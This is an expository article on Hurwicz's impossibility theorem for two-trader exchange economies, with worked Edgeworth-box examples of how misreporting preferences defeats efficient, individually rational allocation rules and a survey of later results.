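# Hurwicz's impossibility theorem for exchange economies and the later results on strategy-proof, efficient allocation

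## Exchange economies and what is asked of an allocation rule

Hurwicz's impossibility theorem concerns trade between people whose tastes are known only to themselves. In 1972 the economist Leonid Hurwicz showed that no rule for reallocating goods between two traders can always achieve all the gains from trade, leave neither trader worse off than without trade, and make honest reporting of preferences each trader's best policy. Over the following decades, other economists dropped or weakened the condition that nobody loses by taking part, and extended the result to any number of traders and goods. The theorem belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from desired outcomes and looks for institutions that would produce them.

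### Traders, goods and preferences

An exchange economy has a finite group of traders, a fixed stock of divisible goods and no production. A bundle specifies a nonnegative amount of each good. Each trader starts with a bundle, called its endowment, and the traders' endowments add up to the total endowment. A division of the goods is feasible if the traders' bundles together use no more than that total. Levin (2006), in *General Equilibrium*, asks students to imagine that the world is about to end and everyone has one last opportunity to trade before consuming what they hold.

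The smallest economy worth studying has two traders and two goods, x and y. Trader 1 owns the only unit of x and trader 2 the only unit of y, so their endowments are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Each trader ranks bundles of goods and cares only about its own bundle. The standard assumptions make these preferences "classical", meaning continuous, increasing in every good, and convex. Continuity means that a small enough change in a bundle never overturns a strict ranking. Convexity means that a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Some of the theorems need strict convexity, under which the mixture is better than either.

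A utility function is a convenient way to write a ranking down. Suppose both traders have the utility function

u(x, y) = √x + √y.

Only the order of the utility numbers matters, not their size. An indifference curve joins all the bundles with the same utility. Its slope gives the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of y a trader would give up for a little more x, per unit of x. For this utility function the rate is √(y/x). A trader holding (x, y) = (0.9, 0.1) has a rate of 1/3. If the other trader holds (0.1, 0.9), its rate is 3. The first would trade away a little x for anything above 1/3 of a unit of y per unit of x, and the second would give up to 3, so a small one-for-one swap makes both better off.

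### The Edgeworth box, efficiency and participation

Economists draw an economy of this size as a box whose width and height are the total amounts of the two goods, here 1 each. Each point (x, y) in the box represents a division of the goods in which trader 1 gets (x, y), measured from the bottom left corner, and trader 2 gets the rest, (1 − x, 1 − y), measured from the top right. The endowment is at the bottom right corner. The diagram is named after Francis Edgeworth, although McLure and Montesano (2019), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, credit the textbook version to Vilfredo Pareto.

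Pareto's name also goes with the usual notion of efficiency. A feasible division is efficient if no other feasible division makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Where both traders hold some of each good and the indifference curves are smooth, efficiency requires equal marginal rates of substitution, since any gap between them leaves room for a swap like the one above. In the example the condition is

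√(y/x) = √((1 − y)/(1 − x)),

which holds exactly when x = y. The efficient divisions therefore form the diagonal of the box, on which trader 1 gets (t, t) and trader 2 gets (1 − t, 1 − t).

The line of efficient points is called the contract curve. Levin uses the name only for the part that both traders prefer to their endowments, while Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, apply it to the whole efficient set. The wider sense suits the theorems better because many of them don't refer to endowments.

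Both ends of the diagonal are efficient, including the point where trader 2 has everything and trader 1 has nothing. As Levin remarks, efficiency does not determine how to share. It rules out only waste, and when traders always want more, giving the total endowment to one person wastes nothing. The later theorems lead to this kind of division.

Individual rationality is a separate requirement that every trader get a bundle at least as good for it as its own endowment. Hurwicz called such arrangements "non-confiscatory", according to Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*. In the example, each endowment has utility √1 + √0 = 1, and the bundle (t, t) has utility 2√t. Trader 1 therefore accepts a point on the diagonal only if t is at least 1/4, and trader 2 only if t is at most 3/4. Points on the diagonal with t from 1/4 to 3/4 are both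 efficient and individually rational.

Both properties are desirable for practical reasons. Tierney (2016) points out in *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules* that a trader who expects to gain on average may still refuse to carry out a trade that turns out to harm them. If the result is inefficient, traders will look for further deals afterwards, and expecting those deals changes how they behave beforehand.

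The contract curve moves when preferences change. Suppose trader 1 now cares more about x, with utility 2√x + √y, while trader 2's utility stays the same. At the midpoint of the box, where each holds (1/2, 1/2), trader 1's marginal rate of substitution is now 2 and trader 2's is still 1, so this division is no longer efficient. Picking an efficient division in every case therefore requires knowing the traders' preferences, which only the traders themselves know.

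### Competitive equilibrium

Markets can reach efficient divisions of goods without anyone collecting the traders' preferences. A competitive (or Walrasian) equilibrium consists of a price for each good and a bundle for each trader, where each bundle is the best the trader can afford by selling their endowment at those prices, and total demand for each good equals its total endowment.

Let the price of y be 1 and the price of x be p. With the original preferences, trader 1 can spend p and demands 1/(1 + p) units of x. Trader 2 can spend 1 and demands 1/(p(1 + p)) units of x. The two demands add up to 1/p, and only one unit exists, so p = 1. Each trader ends with (1/2, 1/2) and a utility of about 1.41, compared with 1 without trade.

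The result lies on the contract curve because, by the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is efficient so long as preferences increase in the goods. To see why, suppose some other feasible division made one trader better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, the bundle of the trader who gains must cost more than that trader could spend, or the trader would have bought it already. Every other trader's new bundle must cost at least what that trader could spend, because otherwise the trader could have bought it, spent the remaining money on a little more of everything and done better than in equilibrium. The new division therefore costs more in total than the endowment. But a feasible division uses no more than the total endowment, so it cannot cost more. The equilibrium is also individually rational, since any trader can always afford to keep its endowment.

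The theorem assumes that traders take prices as given. Levin lists this among the model's "heroic implicit assumptions", and Autor (2025), in *General equilibrium in a pure exchange economy*, includes the absence of market power among the conditions for trade. The assumption may be reasonable when there are thousands of traders, but it is hard to see why someone who owns all of x would take its price as given.

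### Hurwicz's question

The wish to compare markets with other institutions came out of the political controversy over planning in the 1930s and 1940s. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that central planners could in principle replicate the market and even correct its failures. Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied this. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains that the economics of the time could not settle the dispute because proving that free markets are efficient does not prove that a command economy is inefficient. In 1945 Hayek proposed that economists compare institutions by how well they communicate knowledge scattered among many people. According to Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, Hayek also claimed that efficient alternatives to the market would conflict with people's own interests. Maskin finds that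 later theory supports this claim under the added assumption that there are so many traders that none has market power.

Hurwicz made the dispute mathematical by separating the environment from the mechanism, which earlier models had not distinguished. The environment consists of the traders, their endowments and their preferences, none of which anyone designs. The mechanism is the institution. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), following Hurwicz's 1960 paper, describes it as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every collection of messages. The competitive market is then one mechanism among many. Postlewaite and Schmeidler think the main novelty is that Hurwicz started with properties and asked whether any institution has them, rather than starting with an institution and working out its properties.

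### Allocation rules and strategy-proofness

In the simplest mechanism, each trader reports a preference, and an allocation rule f maps the list of reports R = (R₁, …, Rₙ) to a feasible division f(R), in which trader i receives the bundle fᵢ(R). The domain is the set of preferences that traders may have and report. Endowments are public knowledge in this setting, so traders can misreport their preferences but cannot hide their goods.

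Write R₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except i. The rule is strategy-proof if, for every trader i, every true preference Rᵢ, every false report R′ᵢ and every R₋ᵢ,

fᵢ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) is at least as good as fᵢ(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) according to Rᵢ.

In words, no trader can ever get a bundle it prefers by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Game theorists would say that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. This condition is attractive because a trader doesn't have to guess what the others are like or what they will do. Dasgupta and colleagues add that the planner doesn't have to know anything about the traders' psychology beyond basic self-interest. But the condition is strict, and Tierney thinks it is stricter than necessary, because manipulation takes information and effort and real people do not attempt it at every opportunity.

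Any two of the three demands are easy to meet together:

| Rule | Efficient | Individually rational | Strategy-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps its endowment | no | yes | yes |
| One fixed trader always receives the total endowment (a dictatorial rule) | yes | no | yes |
| The competitive rule: compute market-clearing prices from the reports and give each trader its reported demand | yes | yes | no |

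The "yes" entries for the competitive rule assume honest reports. Some economies have several competitive equilibria, so the rule needs a way to choose among them. Hurwicz's theorem is that no rule for two traders has "yes" in all three columns.

### Why direct reports are enough

Few real institutions ask people for their complete preferences. Auctions take bids, and exchanges take orders. But by the revelation principle, no other set of messages can achieve in dominant strategies what asking people directly for their preferences cannot.

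Take any mechanism g, however elaborate, in which each trader has a dominant strategy for every preference it might have. Let sᵢ(Rᵢ) be the message that is dominant for trader i when its preference is Rᵢ. Now build an allocation rule that asks for preferences and plays the original game on the traders' behalf:

f(R) = g(s₁(R₁), …, sₙ(Rₙ)).

If trader i reports R′ᵢ to this rule, the outcome is the same as if the trader had sent the message sᵢ(R′ᵢ) in the original game. Because sᵢ(Rᵢ) was dominant there, sending sᵢ(R′ᵢ) can never give the trader a better result. Honest reporting is therefore dominant under f, and it leads to the same division as the original mechanism. The Nobel Prize account credits the earliest version of this result to Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*. Dasgupta and colleagues state and prove it in the form given here.

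They caution that although telling the truth is a dominant strategy under f, the move from g to f can add dishonest dominant strategies that g did not have. They construct a two-person example in which one of these leads to an inefficient outcome. The example depends on people being indifferent between alternatives, as traders often are. This caveat does not weaken an impossibility theorem, though. If a mechanism with dominant strategies always led to efficient and individually rational divisions, the rule f built from it would be efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. Proving that no such f exists therefore also proves that no such mechanism exists.

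### Why the voting theorem does not settle the matter

By the time economists took up these questions in earnest, Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) had separately published what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It concerns a group choosing one of at least three alternatives. If the members may rank the alternatives in any way, and every alternative wins under some list of rankings, then a strategy-proof rule must be dictatorial in the voting sense, meaning that the same person's favourite always wins.

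The theorem can't be applied directly to the division of goods, even though each division is an alternative and there are infinitely many of them. Its proof relies on every conceivable ranking being possible, and traders' preferences are more limited. Trader 1 will never rank "everything to trader 2" first or prefer (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.6). When there are three traders, trader 1 is indifferent between any two divisions that differ only in what the other two get. Traders can't misreport their preferences as ones that the model excludes, so strategy-proofness constrains a rule less on a small domain than on a large one.

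A strategy-proof rule need not be dictatorial. One example fixes the price of x at one unit of y, whatever the traders report. The rule uses the reports to calculate how much each trader would like to swap at that price, then carries out the smaller amount. With strictly convex preferences, each trader has a single favourite amount and likes a swap less the further it is from that amount. The trader who wants the smaller swap gets their favourite amount, and the other, who would like more, cannot raise the amount by lying. The rule is therefore strategy-proof. It also has infinitely many possible outcomes, and neither trader is a dictator.

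The rule is not efficient. Suppose trader 1 has the earlier utility 2√x + √y and trader 2 has the original √x + √y. Trader 1 wants to swap only 0.2 units, while trader 2 wants to swap 0.5. The rule therefore gives trader 1 (0.8, 0.2) and trader 2 (0.2, 0.8). At this allocation, trader 2 would still offer up to 2 units of y per unit of x, and trader 1 would accept anything above 1.

It also does not follow that restricting preferences reliably avoids the impossibility. Bossert and Weymark (2006), in *Social Choice*, make a parallel point about Arrow's theorem, a related impossibility about combining individual rankings into a social one. Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to economic problems, because their alternatives and preferences have too much structure, but economists have proved versions of it on many economic domains. The effect of restricting preferences in exchange must likewise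 be worked out within the exchange model, and the competitive rule is the natural place to start. Jackson and Barbera (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, count it among the standard rules that are incompatible with individual incentives when there are finitely many traders who may have private information about their preferences.

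## How a trader gains by misreporting demand in a competitive market

The first welfare theorem assumes that traders take prices as given, an assumption Campbell (2012) calls suspect in *Incentive compatibility*. Under the competitive rule, a trader who changes their report also changes the price they face.

Suppose a trader owns all of good x, wants to sell some of it for y, and exaggerates how much it likes x. At the old price, it now offers less x than the other trader wants to buy, so the price of x rises until the market clears. The trader sells less x but gets more y for each unit.

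A trader who slightly exaggerates its demand for the good it sells loses almost nothing by selling slightly less, because at the honest equilibrium it was selling exactly as much as it wanted to at the going price. But the exaggeration raises the price of everything it still sells. A monopolist restricts output for the same reason.

Some real markets work much like the competitive rule. Babaioff, Lucier and colleagues (2013), in *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism*, give the opening price of the New York Stock Exchange and the pricing of copper and gold in London as examples. They say traders in such markets commonly understate their demand to get a better price.

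### One trader lies

Trader 1 again owns the only unit of x and trader 2 the only unit of y. Suppose trader 1 now has the Cobb–Douglas utility xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ and trader 2 has xᵇy¹⁻ᵇ, where the weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. These utilities keep the algebra short because, at any prices, trader 1 spends the fraction a of its income on x and trader 2 spends the fraction b.

Let y cost 1 and x cost p. Trader 1's income is p, the value of its unit of x. It spends ap on x, which buys a units, and (1 − a)p on y. Trader 2's income is 1. It spends b on x, which buys b/p units, and keeps 1 − b units of y. Only one unit of x exists, so

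a + b/p = 1, which gives p = b/(1 − a).

At this price trader 1 ends with the bundle (a, b) and trader 2 with (1 − a, 1 − b).

Trader 1's own weight determines how much x it keeps but not how much y it receives. Trader 2 spends b units of y on x whatever the price, so trader 1 receives the same payment however much x it sells. It therefore does best to sell very little.

Let both true weights be 1/2. If both traders are honest, the price is 1 and each gets (0.5, 0.5), for a utility of 0.5. If trader 1 instead reports a weight of 0.9, the price rises to 5. Trader 1 then gets (0.9, 0.5), and its true utility rises to √0.45, or about 0.67. Trader 2 gets (0.1, 0.5), and its utility drops to about 0.22.

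### Both traders lie

Similarly, trader 2 keeps 1 − b units of its own good, so it gains by reporting a low b, as if it had little use for x. Suppose the rule accepts only weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Without a limit like this, neither trader would have a best report, because a more extreme one would always be slightly better.

Trader 1's best report is then 0.9 and trader 2's is 0.1, whatever the other trader does. Each entry below gives trader 1's true utility and then trader 2's:

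| | Trader 2 reports 0.5 (honest) | Trader 2 reports 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 reports 0.5 (honest) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.67 |
| Trader 1 reports 0.9 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.30, 0.30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a dominant strategy but both would do better if neither used it. When both traders misreport, trader 1 ends with (0.9, 0.1) and trader 2 with (0.1, 0.9). The price is still 1, as it was under honest reporting, because the two misreports offset each other. Neither trader gets better terms, and the amount of x traded falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

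This division is efficient under the reported preferences but not under the true ones. A trader with weight a on x has a marginal rate of substitution of (a/(1 − a)) · (y/x). With the false weights, the rate is 1 for both traders, so no further trade appears to benefit both. With the true weights, the rate is 1/9 for trader 1 and 9 for trader 2, so both would gain from trading more.

The reports also contain no information about the traders' tastes. Trader 1 gets a units of x and a fixed amount of y, so it would report 0.9 even if it cared mostly about y.

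### How much a lie can gain

In the example, trader 1 multiplies their utility by about 1.34 by lying while the other trader is honest. For a true weight a and a reported weight a′, the factor is (a′/a)ᵃ. If a′ is below 1, the factor is less than (1/a)ᵃ, which is largest when a is 1/e, or about 0.37. The factor therefore never exceeds e^(1/e), about 1.44. Polak (2016), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, proves the same bound for two Cobb–Douglas traders who each start with some of both goods.

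Polak also finds that the gain has no upper limit if a trader who owns all of one good may report a weight of exactly 1, which means claiming to have no use for y. The price of y then falls to zero, trader 2 has nothing to spend, and the market can clear with trader 1 holding everything. The standard assumptions exclude such a preference because it is not increasing in both goods.

With three goods, the ceiling of 1.44 does not hold. In one of Polak's examples, the liar is the only trader who wants the third good, and the other trader owns nearly all of it. If the liar reports a weight of 0.05 on that good instead of the true 0.5, the liar still gets all of it, but its price relative to the first good falls to about a tenth of what it would be under a truthful report. The liar's utility rises by a factor of about 1.5.

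An offer curve shows the bundles a trader would choose at each possible price. If trader 1 lies while trader 2 is honest, the outcome must still lie on trader 2's true offer curve, but trader 1 can choose its favourite point there, which is not always the one with the least trade. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, calls this favourite point the monopoly point.

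When both traders have the earlier utility √x + √y, trader 2 spends less on x as its price rises, so trader 1 gains from raising the price only up to a point. This monopoly point is at a price of about 1.75, where trader 1 gets the bundle (0.79, 0.36) and a utility of 1.49, compared with 1.41 under honest reporting. Trader 1 can produce this price by reporting a utility of roughly 2.6√x + √y.

Hiding goods can have the same effect as misreporting tastes. In the Cobb–Douglas example, suppose trader 1 reports its weight honestly but hides 0.8 of its unit of x. It sells half of the remaining 0.2 at a price of 5 and again ends with (0.9, 0.5). Thomson mentions farmers who burn crops and oil companies that misstate their reserves. Preferences are easier to lie about than holdings, because an auditor can sometimes check what a trader owns but nobody can observe preferences directly.

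### The equilibria of the misreporting game

The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 and the restriction to Cobb–Douglas reports were arbitrary. Suppose instead that each trader may report any strictly convex preference. A dominant report can no longer be expected, so economists look for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of reports where neither trader can gain by changing only its own report.

Hurwicz worked out which divisions of two goods between two traders can result. According to Thomson, Hurwicz presented the result in Berkeley in 1974. Any trade implies a price, the amount of y exchanged for each unit of x. A division can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when neither trader trades more than it truly wants to at that price. These divisions fill the region between the two true offer curves, which is lens-shaped if the curves cross only once away from the endowment.

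In the Cobb–Douglas example with true weights of 1/2, each trader, if honest, would give up half a unit of its own good at any price. The lens is therefore the bottom right quarter of the Edgeworth box, where trader 1 has at least 0.5 of x and at most 0.5 of y. The endowment and the competitive division (0.5, 0.5) are at opposite corners of this square, and the earlier outcome (0.9, 0.1) lies between them.

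At the point (0.8, 0.3), trader 1 has sold 0.2 of x for 0.3 of y, a price of 1.5. Given its true preferences, trader 1 would sell a little more x for as little as 0.375 of y per unit. Trader 2 can deter it from doing so by reporting a demand for x under which selling more would lower the price on the whole sale. After that loss, the extra x would bring in only 0.375 of y per unit. Trader 1's report can deter trader 2 from buying more in the same way.

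The competitive division can be an equilibrium outcome, even though honest reporting is not an equilibrium. This requires each trader to report a demand so sensitive to price that the other gains nothing by trying to move the price. Nearly all the other equilibria are inefficient. At any equilibrium, the seller of x would be willing to sell at least as much as they do at the going price, and the buyer would be willing to buy at least as much. If preferences are smooth and both traders end up with some of each good, the seller's marginal rate of substitution is therefore at most the price, and the buyer's is at least the price. Efficiency requires the two rates to be equal, so at an efficient equilibrium both equal the price and the division is competitive.

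The losses can be large. At the endowment, with no trade, both traders have a utility of 0. Near the corner (1, 0.5), trader 1's utility approaches 0.71 and trader 2's approaches 0. No equilibrium leaves a trader worse off than its endowment, because each trader can guarantee at least that utility by reporting honestly. So when traders misreport, the competitive rule remains individually rational but is no longer reliably efficient.

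Hurwicz set aside pairs of reports that allow several market-clearing prices. Otani and Sicilian reached similar results by assuming that traders expect the best of the possible outcomes. Safra (1983), in *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games*, credits them with extending the analysis in 1982 to more goods or more traders, but adds that the general case was still unclear.

A single liar among honest traders usually gains less as the market grows, but the bad equilibria can persist even in a large market. Thomson showed that when a two-trader economy is copied any number of times, every division in the original lens remains an equilibrium outcome, with all copies of a trader getting the same bundle. Small distortions by each trader can together keep the market far from the competitive result. *Limit properties of equilibrium allocations of Walrasian strategic games* (1990)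 shows, however, that under smoothness and regularity conditions, the true competitive allocations of a sufficiently large economy are robust to manipulation.

Babaioff and colleagues bound the loss from misreporting in a different setting, where buyers with plenty of money bid for indivisible items. They assume that raising the price of some items never reduces a buyer's demand for the others, and that nobody bids in a way that risks paying more than their items are worth to them. Every Nash equilibrium then achieves at least a quarter of the greatest possible total value. The two-trader exchange economy has no comparable guarantee, because in one of its equilibria the traders don't trade at all.

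### Whether a different rule could do better

These results concern only the competitive rule. An efficient rule doesn't have to use market prices, and a designer could try choosing a different point on the contract curve.

For example, a rule could give trader 2 its favourite division among those that, according to trader 1's report, are at least as good for trader 1 as its endowment. This rule is efficient and individually rational if both traders are honest. Trader 2 cannot gain by lying, because the rule already gives it the best division that trader 1's report allows. But trader 1 can gain by exaggerating how much it values x. With the utilities √x + √y, honesty gives trader 1 the bundle (0.25, 0.25), which is worth 1 to it, the same as not trading. If it reports 2√x + √y instead, it appears to need more in return for its x, so it gets about (0.57, 0.25), which is worth about 1.25 under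 its true utility.

Hurwicz's 1972 theorem rules out all the other repairs too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) summarizes the theorem by stating that private information precludes full efficiency.

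## Hurwicz's theorem for two traders

The theorem appeared in *Decision and Organization*, a 1972 collection edited by C. B. McGuire and Roy Radner. The matching result for voting was then still a conjecture. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson had suggested in 1961 that no reasonable voting rule for more than two candidates is strategy-proof, and Gibbard and Satterthwaite soon proved it, as Hervé Moulin recounts in the foreword to Trockel's *Social Design* (2019).

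### What the theorem states

Suppose two traders exchange two goods and each owns something at the start. If the domain includes a wide enough class of classical preferences, no allocation rule is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof.

The requirement that each trader own something excludes a trivial case. If one trader owned everything, leaving all the goods with that trader would satisfy all three conditions.

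Accounts of what Hurwicz proved differ. Serizawa (2002), in *Inefficiency of strategy-proof rules for pure exchange economies*, states the result for two traders and two goods, then extends it. Hammond (2018), in *Allocation Mechanisms, Incentives, and Endemic Institutional Externalities*, credits Hurwicz with a stronger result, that every efficient and strategy-proof rule for two traders is dictatorial. But Serizawa includes individual rationality among the 1972 conditions, as do Postlewaite and Schmeidler, and the dictatorship result came later.

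Dasgupta and colleagues trace the term "incentive compatibility" to the same chapter. Hurwicz used it for processes in which no participant would gain by breaking the rules. In a competitive market, the rules require each trader to state what they would really buy at each price. Openly dictating a price is a visible violation. But a trader can also break the rules by stating the demands of someone with different tastes, and nobody can tell, because an honest trader might have those tastes. The theorem is about this hidden violation. When participants report their preferences directly, incentive compatibility in dominant strategies is the same as strategy-proofness.

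Hurwicz's individual rationality condition, which he called "non-confiscatory", applies only to equilibrium outcomes, as Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out. In a mechanism that collects bids or orders, a trader might still lose part of its endowment's value if the other trader sent a message that made no sense for any preference. Postlewaite and Schmeidler would prefer a guarantee that holds whatever the others do. The theorem assumes only the weaker condition, so it also covers mechanisms that meet the stronger one. The two conditions are equivalent when traders report their preferences directly, because every permitted report could then be a trader's true preference. An honest trader therefore does at least as well as its endowment even if the other trader lies.

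### A proof with numbers

Trader 1 again owns the only unit of x and trader 2 the only unit of y. Each trader's true utility is √(xy), the Cobb–Douglas utility with equal weights. Suppose some rule has all three properties.

If both traders are honest, an efficient division must lie on the diagonal of the Edgeworth box. Trader 1 gets (t, t) and trader 2 gets (1 − t, 1 − t), so their utilities are t and 1 − t. Individual rationality does not rule out any of these divisions, because each trader's endowment lacks one of the goods and therefore gives utility 0. The two utilities add up to 1, so at least one trader, say trader 1, gets utility 1/2 or less.

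Now let trader 1 report the utility x + 0.2y while trader 2 stays honest. Trader 1 now appears willing to swap x for y at a rate of five units of y per unit of x, whatever it holds. Where both traders have some of each good, efficiency requires trader 2 to have the same rate:

(1 − y)/(1 − x) = 5, which gives y = 5x − 4.

This is a straight line from (0.8, 0) to (1, 1). The only other efficient divisions give trader 1 no y and less than 0.8 of x.

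Trader 1's reported utility from its endowment is 1, which excludes every division in which it gets no y. On the line, its reported utility is x + 0.2(5x − 4) = 2x − 0.8, which is at least 1 only when x is at least 0.9. The rule must therefore give trader 1 a bundle on the line between (0.9, 0.5) and (1, 1).

The worst of these bundles has a true utility of √0.45, or about 0.67. Trader 1 gets at most 0.5 by reporting honestly, so it gains by lying and the rule is not strategy-proof. If trader 2 is the one who gets 1/2 or less, it can report 0.2x + y. By the same calculation, it then gets a bundle between (0.5, 0.9) and (1, 1), which is also worth at least 0.67 to it. Both cases contradict the assumption that the rule is strategy-proof, which proves the theorem.

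The argument holds however the rule chooses among the acceptable divisions. The incentive to misreport is also substantial. Doubling both goods doubles √(xy), so going from 0.5 to 0.67 is worth as much to a trader as having 34% more of both goods.

The particular utilities don't matter much either. Some versions of the theorem require strictly convex preferences, which rules out reporting x + 0.2y. Trader 1 could report 10√x + √y instead, and the worst acceptable bundle would be about (0.89, 0.33), with a true utility of 0.54. Other versions require preferences that increase in both goods even at the edges of the box, where √(xy) stays at 0. If both traders' true utility is √x + √y, one of them gets at most 1.41 by reporting honestly but can guarantee about 1.49 by reporting x + 0.5y (for trader 1) or 0.5x + y (for trader 2).

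### How a false report narrows the choice

When both traders are honest, an efficient and individually rational rule can give trader 1 any utility from 0 to 1. After the lie, it can give trader 1 only utilities from 0.67 to 1, because the false report rules out the divisions that trader 1 likes least.

It does so by moving the contract curve towards divisions in which trader 1 keeps most of the x, and by making trader 1's endowment look very valuable. That endowment appears to be worth 1 to trader 1, while the total endowment would be worth only 1.2, so trader 1 seems to need a lot of y before it will give up any x.

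Individual rationality makes the lie safe for trader 1. Without this requirement, a rule could respond to the same report by giving trader 1 the bundle (0.5, 0), which is efficient under the reported preferences but worth nothing to trader 1 under their true preferences.

Trader 1 could have used a number other than 0.2. Suppose trader 1 reports x + cy, with c between 0 and 1. Efficiency then requires 1 − x = c(1 − y), and individual rationality requires cy ≥ 1 − x. Together these give y ≥ 1 − y, so trader 1 gets at least half of the y. The worst bundle for trader 1 that meets both conditions is (1 − c/2, 1/2).

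| Reported utility | Worst acceptable bundle | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| x + 0.5y | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.61 |
| x + 0.2y | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.67 |
| x + 0.01y | (0.995, 0.5) | 0.71 |

Trader 1 can gain by choosing a small enough c whenever t, its share under honest reporting, is below about 0.71. Trader 2 can gain whenever t is above about 0.29. Both traders therefore have a reason to lie if the rule divides the goods fairly evenly, with t between these two values.

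The competitive rule would also give trader 1 the worst acceptable bundle after the same report. At a price of 1/c, trader 2 spends half a unit of y on c/2 units of x. Replacing the competitive rule with another efficient and individually rational rule therefore cannot reduce trader 1's gain from this lie.

### Other proofs

Okuyama (2009) reports that Hurwicz first suspected that traders could gain by misreporting their preferences under the competitive rule, and that he developed the general theorem from this suspicion. The paper, *経済環境における耐戦略性*, is a Japanese survey of the theorem and its extensions. It illustrates the theorem with an Edgeworth box in which a trader falsely reports straight indifference curves.

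In the numbers used above, the lie corresponds to x + y. The diagonal remains efficient, but individual rationality now requires t to be at least 1/2. If honesty gives trader 1 less than 1/2, trader 1 gains by lying, and if it gives trader 1 more, trader 2 gains from the mirror-image lie. The remaining case is a rule that chooses exactly 1/2. Okuyama uses a rule that always selects the midpoint of the acceptable range, so the lie moves trader 1 from 1/2 to 3/4. But if a rule chooses 1/2 both before and after the lie, as the competitive rule does, this particular lie gains nothing. Any c below 1 covers this case too.

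The lecture slides *Information in networked world* (Schwartz, 2016) present a shorter proof based on a 1994 article by Banerjee. Trader 1 owns (0.5, 0) and has the utility xy. Trader 2 owns (0.5, 1) and has the utility 2x + y. Every efficient and individually rational division gives trader 1 a bundle between (0, 0) and (0.25, 0.5), because trader 2's endowment is worth 2 to trader 2. Trader 1 therefore values its own bundle at no more than 0.125 and trader 2's bundle at no less than 0.375.

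The proof then assumes anonymity, meaning that a trader's bundle depends on the reports and not on the trader's identity. If each trader reports the other's preferences, they swap bundles and trader 1 is better off. Schwartz treats this as a violation of incentive compatibility, but strategy-proofness only rules out gains from changing one trader's report, and here both reports have changed.

Anonymity could repair the argument. If trader 1 alone lies, both traders report 2x + y and must get the same bundle, (0.5, 0.5), which is worth 0.25 to trader 1. But trader 2 started with (0.5, 1), so equal treatment takes half of its y and gives it nothing in return. When endowments are this unequal and the reports contain only preferences, anonymity contradicts individual rationality even if no one lies. The longer proof is better because it doesn't need the extra condition.

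### Any two of the conditions are compatible

The competitive rule, dictatorship and no trade each satisfy a different pair of the conditions, as the earlier table showed. The preferences used in the proof alone show where each rule fails.

Under the competitive rule, trader 1 gets the bundle (0.9, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.5) by reporting the utility function x + 0.2y. Reporting the false Cobb–Douglas weight of 0.9 gives trader 1 the same gain.

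A dictatorial rule that always gives everything to trader 1 is individually rational as long as trader 2 has the utility √(xy), because trader 2's endowment contains only y, which has no value without x under that utility. The rule is not individually rational when trader 2's true utility is 0.2x + y, because it takes away an endowment that is then worth 1 to trader 2.

If everyone keeps its endowment, two traders with the utility √(xy) stay at 0 when they could each have 0.5.

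The earlier rule with a fixed price of one unit of y per unit of x is also individually rational and strategy-proof. When both traders have utility √(xy), each wants to swap half a unit and ends up with (0.5, 0.5). This allocation is efficient, so a rule with these two properties can be efficient in the economy that the proof starts from.

The fixed-price rule is inefficient when trader 1's utility really is x + 0.2y. This trader won't sell a unit of x for one unit of y, so no trade takes place, yet both traders would gain by swapping 0.1 of x for 0.6 of y. If the designer changed the rule to give this trader such favourable terms, a trader with utility √(xy) would claim to have the same tastes. The fixed price prevents that lie because no trader gets better terms, even one who really has those tastes. Jackson and Barbera show that this kind of loss is general, because strategy-proof exchange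 has to take place in a finite number of proportions set in advance.

### How much the theorem claims

The proof needs only two possible preferences for each trader, √(xy) and one that the trader might falsely report. Allowing more preferences cannot help the designer, because a rule with all three properties on a larger domain would also have them on the smaller one. Okuyama proves this explicitly and notes that the idea appears in earlier work by Dasgupta and colleagues.

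The theorem depends on both traders having private information. If trader 2's preferences were public knowledge, the rule could give trader 1 its favourite division among those that trader 2 would accept. The similar rule considered earlier failed only because the other trader could exaggerate what it needed, which trader 2 could not do here.

The theorem also depends on which preferences the domain contains. If the traders with endowments (1, 0) and (0, 1) could have only Cobb–Douglas preferences, each endowment would always give its owner utility 0. A dictatorial rule would then satisfy all three conditions, since no allocation could leave a trader worse off than their endowment. Okuyama cites another exception for two traders who want the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

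The other strong assumption is that honesty must be best whatever the other trader reports. The proof doesn't rely on strange behaviour by the other trader, who is honest in each of its steps. But the lie is not best in every case either. The table below gives the bundles that an efficient and individually rational rule can assign to trader 1:

| | Trader 2 reports √(xy) | Trader 2 reports 0.2x + y |
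|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 reports √(xy) | (t, t), with t from 0 to 1 | between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.1) |
| Trader 1 reports x + 0.2y | between (0.9, 0.5) and (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

If both traders report a strong liking for the good they already own, the only acceptable division is no trade. If trader 1's true utility is √(xy), this leaves trader 1 with a utility of 0. Under the competitive rule, trader 1 would have received (0.5, 0.1) by reporting honestly, for a utility of about 0.22.

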